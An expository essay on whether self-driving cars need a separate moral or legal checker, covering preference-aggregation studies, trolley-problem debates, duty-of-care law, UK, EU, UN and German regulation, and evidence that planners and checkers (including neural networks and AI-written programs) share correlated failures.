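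However, this checker would rarely intervene, because a reasonably good planner seldom proposes maneuvers that would intimidate pedestrians, and many of the worst maneuvers it might propose are already illegal. Lowering the threshold to 60% would catch more of the inconsiderate overtakes that trouble cyclists every day, but it would also impose the majority's view on questions where two in five people disagree.

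### Putting the question to a vote

Another reply to disagreement is that societies make decisions without agreeing, usually by voting. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a system that learns each voter's preferences and combines them to make a decision. They used 18.3 million Moral Machine choices from 1.3 million people.

The system describes each possible outcome *x* by 23 numbers, such as how many children it would kill and whether the victims are passengers. Each voter has a list of weights β, one for each number, and the voter's score for an outcome is the weighted sum β·*x*. The model assumes that the probability of the voter preferring outcome *x* to outcome *z* is

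*P*(*x* over *z*) = Φ(β·(*x* − *z*))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If *x* scores one point more than *z*, the probability is 84%. The computer finds the weights that best fit each voter's choices. A car could not consult 1.3 million models in an emergency, so the researchers averaged all the weights into a single list. The car picks the outcome with the highest average score, and they proved that many common voting rules would also accept this outcome as a winner under their model.

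The averaged list picked the same winner as a simulated vote among the individual models in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten, so averaging loses little information. This agreement does not establish that the models represent the voters accurately, because nobody knows how the real voters would have chosen in those cases. In tests with artificial voters, whose preferences the researchers knew, the learned models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter, whereas the real voters had made about 14 each. Noothigattu and colleagues mention later work that improves on this by assuming that voters resemble one another.

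Averaging can also be unfair to minorities. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, treat each group's weights as an arrow. The wider the angle between two arrows, the more often the groups disagree. Suppose 30% of people belong to a minority whose arrow is at 90 degrees to the majority's. The averaged arrow then lies about 23 degrees from the majority's, and the minority gets its way in 23/90, or 26%, of the disputes. The minority's share shrinks as the groups disagree more, falling to about 13% when the angle is 150 degrees.

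The result gets worse if people exaggerate. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can always cancel out the minority's answers by misreporting its preferences. Whenever the two groups reach a point where neither can gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. Picking a voter at random and following that person's preferences would give a 30% minority its way in 30% of disputes on average and remove any reason to lie, but few people would want a car's behaviour in a crash to depend on a random draw. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests rules that share out influence over a series of decisions, using models of each country's Moral Machine answers as voters. The paper warns that its results do not justify using such models to automate moral reasoning.

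Voting also works better as a fallback than as a veto, because it finds the option that voters dislike least without establishing whether that option is acceptable. Noothigattu and colleagues would use it only when the car has no technical way left to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it. To get a veto, developers would instead have to ask voters which trajectories a car should never drive.

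### Whether trolley cases matter

Much of this evidence comes from versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that it is a poor model for programming cars. The person in the trolley problem has to decide alone and at once, whereas companies and regulators can discuss a car's behaviour for years in advance. The problem also leaves out legal and moral responsibility, and it treats outcomes as certain, although a real car has to act on probabilities.

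In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), Johannes Himmelreich argues that, rather than trolley problems, ethicists should study mundane situations such as approaching a crossing with poor visibility or turning across oncoming traffic. Each involves a small risk, but a fleet repeats the choice millions of times. According to Chen and colleagues, Lin makes a similar point about the distance a car keeps from the vehicle ahead or from a cyclist.

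Crash statistics support this shift in attention. Etzioni and Etzioni cite a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013, which is about one death for every 9,000 years of driving at 10,000 miles a year. Very few of those deaths involve a choice between victims, while a driver might pass a cyclist every day.

Geoff Keeling argues in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020) that trolley cases need not be realistic, because they are meant to isolate one moral consideration at a time, much as a laboratory experiment isolates one cause. If people think it wrong to favor a passenger over a pedestrian when one of them will certainly die, that is some reason to think it wrong when the car is only dividing a risk between them. Bonnefon and colleagues add that even very improbable events will happen once millions of driverless cars are on the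 road.

Unrealistic cases can reveal what people care about, as Keeling argues, and they matter for a fallback that has to choose between harms, but they provide few of the quantities that a checker needs. *How does the method change what we measure?*, which compares dilemmas in text and virtual reality, treats surveys about such dilemmas as a way to inform debate and suggest starting values for formal models, not as a blueprint for cars. An engineer who knows that 76% of people would sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians still cannot work out how many seconds a car should wait to reduce a cyclist's risk of injury from two in a million to one in a million.

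## Whether traffic law and the duty of care already settle the moral questions

How long a car should wait behind a cyclist is also a legal question, because drivers owe cyclists a duty of care. Some engineers think the law's answers are complete enough to make a separate moral checker unnecessary. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), for example, argue in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* that developers only have to turn existing legal principles into engineering requirements, "with no need for new laws or endless philosophical debate".

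Chris Gerdes, the Stanford engineer who co-wrote the paper with five others, had proposed in 2016 treating most traffic laws as costs that other costs could outweigh. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, the later project was a collaboration with Ford, whose corporate policy is "Always follow the law". The group wanted to know whether that policy applied to automated driving, and when, if ever, a car could ethically break a traffic law.

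### Driving as a social contract

A traffic code is only part of the law. Court decisions and jury instructions explain what the code means and when a driver may depart from it. D'Amato and colleagues call these sources together a social contract for driving, with the duty of care as its central term. California's jury instructions, for example, require drivers to look out for pedestrians, obstacles and other vehicles and to control their speed. A 1959 decision adds that drivers must swerve as well as brake if that is a reasonable way to avoid a collision.

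D'Amato and colleagues adopt a theory of the social contract on which the only ethical requirement is to follow the duties that the law defines. On this theory, a car that reliably meets its duty of care to everyone satisfies both law and morality. Nothing in American traffic codes or appeal decisions obliges a driver to work out which crash would be best for society, so the car has no such obligation either. D'Amato and colleagues note that Henry Prakken, who studied Dutch traffic law, also thinks legal and ethical requirements almost completely coincide, because both serve safety and efficiency.

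Court decisions remove many apparent conflicts between law and morality. Texas requires drivers to stay in their lane as far as is practical, but an appeals court there has said that it is no offence to move over for a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane. In an emergency, a driver can also plead necessity. A Californian judge, in a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, wrote that nobody has to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". Under Florida's jury instructions on necessity, the danger must be real and imminent, the driver must not have caused it intentionally and must have had no reasonable alternative to breaking the law, and the harm avoided must outweigh the harm caused.

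From this material D'Amato and colleagues derive four principles:

- **Principle 0:** The car keeps its duty of care to every road user, and never breaches its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
- **Principle 1:** The car may break a traffic rule only to avoid or lessen an imminent collision. There must be no lawful way to avoid it, obeying the rule must be likely to cause greater harm, and breaking it must not breach the duty owed to anyone else.
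- **Principle 2A:** In all other cases, the car obeys explicit traffic rules.
- **Principle 2B:** Where a rule calls for judgement, the car chooses manoeuvres that keep traffic moving, as long as they carry no unreasonable risk.

Engineers would turn these principles into distances around the car. The "duty of care envelope" is the smallest distance from another road user that satisfies the duty, given the speed, road surface and weather. The "collision envelope" is close to zero, with an allowance for sensor error. If the planner predicts that someone will enter only the duty of care envelope, the car has to restore the distance without breaking a traffic rule. If it predicts that someone will enter the collision envelope, that counts as an imminent collision, which can justify breaking a traffic rule.

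Suppose a pedestrian steps out on a road with a double centre line, and braking alone will not prevent a crash. If the opposite lane is empty, the car crosses the line, provided it expects to be back within the rules or safely stopped by the end of the manoeuvre. If a vehicle is coming the other way, the car stays in its lane, brakes as hard as it can and hits the pedestrian. A rule-based checker could enforce all of this through written conditions, so on this view the legal checker also does the moral checker's job.

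### Choices that the law leaves open

The second half of that example does not follow from the law alone. Florida's necessity defence compares the harm avoided with the harm caused. D'Amato and colleagues replace this comparison with a ban on ever breaching the duty to a third person, and they count any collision as harm, however minor. Suppose swerving would save the pedestrian's life but bring the car slightly closer to an oncoming van than the duty of care envelope allows, without hitting the van. Their principles forbid the swerve, though a jury might well excuse a human driver who made it. They defend the ban by quoting the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin: "Rights trump utility". That is a respectable position, but a utilitarian would reject it, so they have taken a side in the philosophical debate they hoped to avoid.

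D'Amato and colleagues also put morality ahead of the law in one case. A driver who created an emergency may be unable to plead necessity for breaking a traffic rule. They say that a car in this position should still break the rule to avoid injuring someone, because that is the ethical outcome. Few people would disagree with that moral judgment.

The law also leaves open how much care is reasonable. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that people should take a precaution when

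*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose waiting behind a cyclist reduces the risk of injury from two in a million to one in a million. If an injury counts as a loss of $500,000, the wait is worth 50 cents. At $20 an hour, that pays for 90 seconds of one passenger's time, or about 22 seconds if three other drivers are queuing behind. So the formula does give an answer, but the answer depends on the value of an injury and on whether the queue counts. It is also a utilitarian calculation, which is hard to reconcile with a duty that no benefit to others can outweigh.

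Gerdes says in *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles* that a simple model can translate reasonableness into engineering terms while leaving developers some freedom to differ. They have a lot of freedom in choosing a car's position within its lane. A car might have a cyclist in a bike lane on its right and a lorry approaching on its left. Several positions in the lane are legal and leave both the required distance. Moving 30 centimetres to the left might lower the cyclist's risk of injury from 4 in 10 million to 2, and raise the passenger's from 1 to 2. Once every option is reasonable, the duty of care doesn't determine how to divide that risk, and a planner like Geisslinger's needs weights to do it. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) say in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*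 that researchers have neglected such routine decisions, including how to overtake cyclists.

The law also permits some things that many people think are wrong. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, asks whether a car should accept a small risk to itself and its passengers to protect others from an equal or greater risk. For instance, an empty robotaxi could stop behind a motorcyclist who has fallen on a dark road and shield them from traffic. English and American law generally impose no duty to rescue a stranger, so a car that drove carefully around the motorcyclist would probably break no rule. In Germany, failing to help after an accident can be a crime.

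Some wrongs may not be visible in any single trajectory. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* points out that people widely assume driving is a permissible way to impose risk on others, and that philosophers have given the ethics of driving little attention. If an operator sent a thousand cars a day past a primary school to save each passenger 20 seconds, parents might reasonably object even though every car drove lawfully. But a moral checker that examined one trajectory at a time would not veto any of these trips either, so the example supports regulating routes more than adding a checker.

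Defenders of the legal view can reply, often correctly, that the duty of care is open-ended and that any seriously inconsiderate manoeuvre breaches it. But the wider the duty, the less guidance it gives engineers in advance, because somebody still has to judge what a reasonable driver would do. Courts usually make that judgement after a crash or a citation. D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge that very few traffic violations reach an appeals court, and that a state court's ruling applies only in that state.

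### What lawmakers require

Lawmakers have begun to fill some of these gaps. Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. It travels legally if it has "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". This standard limits the probability of an infraction, so the Act does not require a veto, and a good enough planner could meet the standard without a checker.

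The Act is stricter once a vehicle is on the road, because a single infraction gives the transport secretary grounds to suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The secretary does not have to do so, and could treat a car that crosses a solid line to avoid a child differently from one that crosses it to save time. But this discretion gives developers no formula for telling the two cases apart.

The standard for safety is the careful and competent human driver. The UK government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (June 2026) contains ten draft principles for applying it, several of which are relevant to problems with legal and learned checkers. Principle 1 covers the Highway Code as well as traffic law, so the simulated car that obeyed every "must" and ignored every "should" would presumably fail. Principle 7 includes being considerate around pedestrians, cyclists and others at particular risk.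 Principle 10 says that data on human driving should be representative of drivers who follow traffic rules, which is a reason not to fit a speed cap to data from drivers who speed.

Principle 6 concerns how cars distribute risk. It includes minimising risk to everyone while "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". European Union law has a different test. European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk, for occupants and other road users, that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. The difference could matter a great deal, as these invented figures for deaths over the same distance show:

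| | Human drivers | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 700 | 300 | 500 |
| Cyclists | 100 | 115 | 70 |
| Total | 800 | 415 | 570 |

If risk is measured by deaths, both fleets satisfy the European definition, and Fleet A does better on it. Under the British draft, the transport secretary could refuse Fleet A because cyclists' deaths rise by 15%, and accept Fleet B even though 155 more people die than with Fleet A. The law would leave the minister to make the moral judgment of whether a 15% increase is disproportionate when total deaths fall by almost half.

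The trade-off may not arise in practice. The consultation cites Waymo's own research on 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, which reports 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes and 82% fewer cyclist injury crashes than with human drivers. These figures cover one company in American cities, but they suggest that automated cars can make every group safer. A checker on an individual car would not help enforce the principle either, because a disproportionate risk to a group appears only over many journeys.

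The meaning of "careful and competent" is also unsettled. Participants in six government workshops moderately supported the standard but often found it ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining it more concretely as the skill of a driver who could qualify to train as a driving examiner. The British government rejected a numerical target for now, partly because trial fleets will be too small to show whether vehicles have met one. The UK government's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (May 2026) proposed that manufacturers explain how they apply the standard, and allowed for different methods. Two companies could therefore follow the same law with different ideas of a careful driver.

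None of the British principles is in force yet. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives 9 September 2026 as the end of the consultation and the second half of 2027 as the expected date for the full system. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the government would present the final statement in 2027. Both Houses must approve it before the transport secretary can authorise any vehicle under the Act.

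### The UN regulation and the German rules

An international regulation is further along. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries approved identical rules under two UN agreements in June 2026. Approval takes longer to become final under the older agreement. United Nations (2026) announced on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted under that agreement unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties object within six months. Blocking it would take 13 objections by the end of January 2027.

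The United States belongs only to the newer agreement. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says each country then follows its own process for adopting the rules. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) predicts that the United States will almost certainly not add them to its regulations.

According to Sidley, the January 2026 draft requires an automated vehicle to drive without causing a collision and to aim to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. The manufacturer has to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, but the draft sets no numerical limits. The requirement to reduce severity does not settle whose injuries to reduce when steering away from one person endangers another.

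A commission appointed by the German government published 20 ethical rules for automated driving in 2017. They put human life ahead of animals and property. In an unavoidable crash, they prohibit choosing between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and prohibit offsetting victims against one another. The commission allowed that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, but said people involved in creating a risk must not sacrifice those who are not involved. It also thought real dilemmas depend too much on the situation for anyone to standardise the right decision.

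A German act of 2021 made the priority of human life and the ban on weighing personal features legally binding. The ban is a good hard constraint because a developer can largely satisfy it by withholding personal features from the planner when it compares possible victims. But the act does not determine which of two strangers a car should avoid. *How to regulate moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars* therefore describes the act's treatment of moral dilemmas as "(non-)regulation".

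The act also differs from the American principles in ordinary traffic. If a German car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it has to stop safely and may suggest a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to allow it. Where the local code lets drivers cross the centre line to pass an obstruction, D'Amato and colleagues would let the car itself decide that a double-parked vehicle counts as one. GRVA's *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* describes China's own method of testing compliance, which applies 398 criteria covering 12 core driving tasks in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads. A company could have its cars load different legal rules at a border. But if morality were only local law, a car's moral obligations would change there too, and few people think that a cyclist deserves less care on one side of a border than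 on the other.

### Violations by cars already on the road

The law also can't settle moral questions unless companies follow it. Waymo's cars received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, or about 15 a day, and have also received tickets in Austin. Its cars have repeatedly passed stopped school buses too. In October 2025, federal regulators opened an inquiry into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the company's driver-assistance software, which a human is supposed to supervise, had run red lights and driven against traffic.

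Violations like these can have very different causes. The classifications in the first two rows of this table are plausible but unconfirmed, because the cause is often unclear from the public record.

| Cause | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The car misreads the scene | A Tesla that does not recognise a red light | Better perception |
| A rule is missing, or its conditions are incomplete | Waymo cars that pass stopped school buses | Add or correct the rule, and test it |
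| The operator chooses to break the rule | Tesla's "rolling stops", and some of Waymo's stops in loading zones | Stronger enforcement, or a change in the law |

Tesla's rolling stops are the clearest case of a deliberate violation. A software setting let its cars roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour, until Tesla disabled it in a 2022 recall after discussions with the federal regulator. Waymo told the *Washington Post* in 2025 that its cars sometimes stop briefly in commercial loading zones when the only alternatives are a congested main road or a place far from the passenger's destination. Ticket counts do not separate deliberate violations like these from those caused by misread signs.

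Only the deliberate violations test the view that law settles the moral questions, because in the other cases the company presumably wanted the car to obey the law. D'Amato and colleagues argue that convenience does not justify breaking an explicit rule, and that a company that thinks a rule is pointless should take it up with regulators. This would have ruled out rolling stops, but it is harder to accept when a passenger who uses a wheelchair needs to get out near a door and the only free space is an empty loading bay. A brief stop there may inconvenience nobody, while a legal stop next to a bike lane may lead the passenger to open a door into a cyclist's path. Ticket counts are therefore a poor measure of how often cars wrong people.

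### Liability, public panels and consent

Bryan Casey, a legal scholar, argued in the 2017 article *Amoral Machines* that companies will program robots to limit their legal liability, whatever philosophers recommend. Casey models these companies on the "bad man" described by the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, a person who cares about the law only because of its penalties. Suppose a parking ticket costs $100 and the city catches one illegal stop in 200. Each illegal stop then costs the operator an average of 50 cents, so a company that considers only penalties will stop illegally whenever doing so is worth more than 50 cents to it, even if the stop delays everyone behind the car.

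This prediction about companies does not show that the law is morally right, but it implies that a company has little financial reason to install a moral checker that slows its cars down without reducing its liability or fines. People who want cars to be more considerate than the law requires may get further by changing the law than by designing a better checker. The penalties also have to apply to driverless cars. Until July 2026, California's police had no clear way to ticket one for a moving violation, because the rules assumed a human driver.

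Brad Templeton, who worked on Google's early self-driving cars, has proposed that a public panel, rather than developers, decide the difficult questions. A panel could decide, for example, how much extra risk a passenger should accept to give a cyclist more room. Its answer would apply to every company, and people could see who had made it. But a panel can answer only the questions somebody brings to it, and engineers would still have to turn its answers into conditions that a car can measure. If its decisions were binding, they would become part of the law. The proposal is therefore compatible with the legal view, but it implies that the existing law is incomplete.

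An article in ERCIM News proposes another kind of social contract, in which developers would write a simple set of rules in advance and ask all road users to consent to them. It argues for simple rules because they make cars easy to predict. D'Amato and colleagues, by contrast, treat existing traffic law as the contract, although no pedestrian has individually agreed to it. Asking for consent would make the contract more literal, but getting consent from all road users would be at least as hard as passing a law.

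### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The disagreement is partly about facts that researchers could collect. They could take a random sample of trajectories that both a legal checker and a group of traffic lawyers had accepted, and ask a panel that included drivers, cyclists and pedestrians whether each trajectory wronged somebody. The researchers should not mention the law to the panel, because Huang's experiment suggests that people's moral judgments shift towards what the law requires.

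If at least 95% of the panel objected to a trajectory, it would be a strong candidate for a wrong that the law permits. If the panel found no such case among 3,000 lawful overtakes, researchers could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. That would be good evidence that a moral checker would rarely be needed for overtaking, although a fleet of 1,000 cars that each overtook ten cyclists a day could still make up to ten such passes every day. If the panel found many cases, lawmakers could write new rules for the ones with something measurable in common, and developers could use the rest to train or test a moral checker.

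A second study could test how much the duty of care settles in advance. Researchers would give the same recordings to lawyers or retired judges, working separately, and ask whether each driver took reasonable care. If the lawyers or judges mostly agreed, engineers could fit a duty of care envelope to their answers. If their answers on close passes differed as widely as the ethical theories do, courts could still settle individual disputes, but the law would give a developer little help in choosing between a passing distance of 1.5 and 1.8 metres.

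## Whether a separate checker fails independently of the planner

Even if the law settled every moral question, a car would still need something to catch the plans that break it. A separate checker does this well only if it usually works when the planner fails. Suppose the planner proposes a violation once in 100,000 decisions and the checker misses 1 violation in 100. If they fail independently, so that a mistake by the planner makes a mistake by the checker no more likely, the car commits a violation in

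1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

of its decisions. Now suppose that half of the planner's violations come from perception errors that the checker shares. For example, both might place a cyclist half a metre further from the car than the cyclist really is. The checker then misses all of that half and 1 in 100 of the rest:

1/100,000 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 1/100) ≈ 1/200,000

That is about fifty times as many violations. At ten decisions a second, the car commits one every 5.5 hours instead of every 278 hours.

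Making the checker more accurate would hardly help. If it missed only 1 in 1,000 of the violations that don't come from shared errors, the total number of missed violations would fall by less than 1%. Reducing the fraction of violations that come from shared errors from a half to a twentieth would cut the total by 88%.

### What a planner and a checker can share

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single fault makes two components wrong at the same time. A planner and its checker can share at least four things that lead to such a failure.

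| What they share | How one fault can mislead both |
|---|---|
| Sensors and perception | Dirt on a camera hides a cyclist, so the planner proposes a close pass and the checker has no gap to measure |
| Training data | Both learned from recordings in which drivers often pass cyclists at one metre |
| A base model | Developers adapted both from one large network that often mistakes a stopped school bus for a parked one |
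| A reading of the rule | One team assumed that a car need not yield until a pedestrian steps off the kerb, and used that assumption for both |

Waymo's planner and its validation signals, for instance, come from the same foundation model.

Perception errors are especially hard to contain because everything downstream depends on perception. According to Chen and colleagues, the software in the 2018 Uber crash kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, so neither the prediction software nor the planner could produce a reasonable way to avoid her. A checker using the same list of objects would have had the same problem.

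How much this matters depends on how often perception fails. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) includes a case in which the driving policy is a thousand times more likely to fail once perception has failed. Perception fails only once in 100,000 times in that case, so these failures add about 1% to the total. The paper assumes these values, so developers would need to measure their own to know whether the figure for their cars is closer to 1% or to a half.

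### Programs written by separate teams

The best-known test of independence used ordinary software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two American universities write the same program from one specification, without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all of them on a million more.

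Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right output more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, and eight failed together on two of them. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 tests.

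About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and at least two students tested for only one of these angles. Students at both universities made the shared mistakes, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame either, since an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities. One of their explanations is that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake.

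*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies, writing in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million further tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many computed the circle that passes through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language often made no difference. Among the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

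Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues had three programs vote, the average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 to 131. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have fallen below one.

A checker has an easier job than these programs because it judges a plan instead of producing one. But a planner and a checker must both handle the hard parts of a traffic rule, such as where a junction begins or when a pedestrian counts as waiting to cross. Separate teams, or separate AI agents, are most likely to make the same mistake on these parts.

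### Errors shared by neural networks

The largest measurements of shared errors between neural networks come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

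For a veto, it matters whether both networks fail on the same case, not whether they give the same wrong answer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this directly. They tested how often two models accept the same false statement, using 15 models from five families. If the models accept false statements at rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and *c* is the correlation between their errors, then

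*P*(both wrong) = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *c* √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)) √(*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

The first term is the value expected under independence, and the second is the effect of shared errors. In one set of tests, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' judgments, that share rose slightly. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that a checker's accuracy matters more than its family.

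That conclusion may not apply to cars, because the models in the study were wrong so often. If each model accepts 20% of false statements, the first term is 4%. In the driving example, the planner errs once in 100,000 decisions and the checker would miss a violation in 1 scene out of 100, so the first term is only 1 in 10 million. With error rates this low and unequal, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.03, and a correlation of 0.016 is enough to cause the fifty-fold increase in violations. A correlation that would look negligible in a comparison of language models could therefore undermine a car's safety case.

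Driving networks also share weaknesses. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) edited road scenes to add unusual hazards and tested seven planners on them. The best one complied with the safety requirement in only 21% of cases. Any two planners must therefore have failed together in at least 58% of cases, whether or not their errors were related. If one of these planners checked another, it would miss most of the hazards that the other missed. The benchmark chose difficult cases, so these figures are weak evidence about routine driving.

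### Ways to make failures less alike

Giving the checker its own sensors is the most direct remedy. Low sun can blind a camera while radar still measures distances. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that redundant sensors may not help when a software fault freezes or delays the data before the system combines it, or when bad weather affects a sensor that is already worn or out of position. These errors can look like ordinary clutter, so the system may treat them as real objects. Separate sensing is also easier for collision checks than for legal checks, because lidar can detect a pedestrian without a camera's help but cannot tell whether a traffic light is red.

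A simpler checker has fewer places for faults, and engineers may be able to prove that it works as designed. But it may have too little information to recognise an acceptable plan. In the *Synergistic Simplex* experiment, the lidar safety layer kept braking for a harmless obstacle in the next lane until it received lane positions from the car's main software. Because those positions come from the system the layer is supposed to supervise, engineers have to show that wrong positions could never make the layer ignore an obstacle in the car's path.

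Developers can also build the planner and checker by different methods. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compared a rule-based planner with one trained by trial and error. The rule-based planner was safe in routine traffic but got stuck where drivers have to negotiate, while the trained one negotiated better but gave a less comfortable ride. A hybrid of the two did better than the other planners in nearly all settings. This is good evidence that different methods have different strengths, but the test did not measure how often both planners failed in the same scene.

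None of these remedies helps if everyone involved has misread the rule. To catch a shared misreading, a company would need to have lawyers who had not seen the planner's rules write the checker's conditions directly from the statute. No statute exists for a moral checker's conditions. If developers train both the planner and the checker on the public's judgments, both will miss any wrong that the public overlooks.

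### Nvidia's two driving systems

The Mercedes-Benz CLA combines several of these remedies. It runs Nvidia's learned end-to-end driver alongside a classical safety stack, and Kani, in Nvidia's account, says the pair provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. Nvidia's product page says the classical stack has its own safety-certified perception and planning. A diagram in an Nvidia product brief (2025) shows the car following either a "Validated E2E Plan" or a "Fallback Plan". Nvidia's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* calls the checks "independent".

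These are all the company's own claims. If they are accurate, the design is reasonable, because a rule-based system with separate perception is less likely to repeat a neural network's mistakes than a second network trained on the same data. But separate perception software can still depend on the same cameras, and these accounts do not include the number of scenes in which both systems fail.

Outside organisations have assessed parts of the system. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, certified Nvidia's operating system for cars and some of its engineering processes, while its rival TÜV Rheinland assessed the driving software against UN requirements for complex electronics. Euro NCAP, which rates car safety in Europe, named the CLA its best performer of 2025 after testing crash protection and features such as automatic emergency braking. None of these assessments measured whether the two driving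 systems fail independently. The CLA also offers only driver assistance, so the human driver is supposed to catch what both systems miss.

According to Nvidia's chief executive in TechInformed, the car switches to the classical stack when confidence is low, but a network can also be confidently wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small study of language models, found that models from two companies were often confident when they gave the same wrong answer. If a car's perception system confidently classified a stopped school bus as parked, the car would not switch to the classical stack. A checker that tested every plan, regardless of confidence, might still catch the error.

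### When a monitor makes driving worse

A checker that fails independently can still do more harm than good if it intervenes at the wrong times. Li and colleagues tested two runtime monitors on a language-guided planner, running each set-up five times on 16 simulated routes in eight towns. One monitor was supposed to take over if the car steered against its instructions or got stuck. The other braked hard whenever it predicted a collision within two seconds. The table shows the results for a version of the planner they had trained further on ranked examples of good and bad driving. The driving score again combines progress with penalties, and an infraction score of 1 means no infractions.

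| Set-up | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 32.5 | 44.9% | 0.754 |
| With the direction monitor | 33.2 | 44.5% | 0.787 |
| With the braking monitor | 22.0 | 33.7% | 0.658 |
| With better scene descriptions | 40.5 | 51.9% | 0.789 |
| With better descriptions and the direction monitor | 35.7 | 48.6% | 0.754 |

When the planner had only its usual descriptions of the scene, the direction monitor raised the driving score by 0.7 points. It raised the original planner's score by 1.6 points, but both gains are small enough to be chance. When the planner had better descriptions, the monitor lowered the score by 4.7 points. It never took over in the 96 logged runs, so the harm came from its constant limit on the controls, which capped steering at 80% of the maximum. The better-informed planner sometimes needed to steer more sharply than that to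 avoid a hazard.

The braking monitor was much worse. It often predicted collisions that were not going to happen, so the car kept stopping and starting, and the simulator ended routes early for lack of progress. Infractions also got worse, so the lost progress didn't make the car safer. Two seconds is a standard threshold for warning a human about a collision, but it may be a bad one for taking control. The experiment used one fairly old planner, so other planners might respond differently. It still shows why developers have to test a checker with the planner it will supervise, and test it again when the planner improves.

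### Why stopping is not always safe

Some systems can enter a safe state when something goes wrong. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway software in which two programs control the signals, and the signals turn red if the programs disagree. A train waiting at a red signal is usually safe because the signalling keeps other trains away from it, but a car that stops in a motorway lane has no such protection.

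Suppose a false veto makes a car stop just beyond a bend, and a driver coming round the bend at 30 m/s (108 km/h) first sees it from 80 metres away. The driver takes one second to react, then brakes at 6 m/s². Stopping would take 30 + 75 = 105 metres, so the driver hits the stationary car at about 17 m/s (62 km/h). Stopping on a level crossing or in a smoky tunnel could be worse.

Pulling over is often better than stopping in the lane, but it requires the car to find a clear shoulder and check for cyclists. If the veto followed a perception failure, the fallback may depend on the same faulty perception data. The car could keep a recent plan that it checked before the fault, but such a plan is only good for a few seconds.

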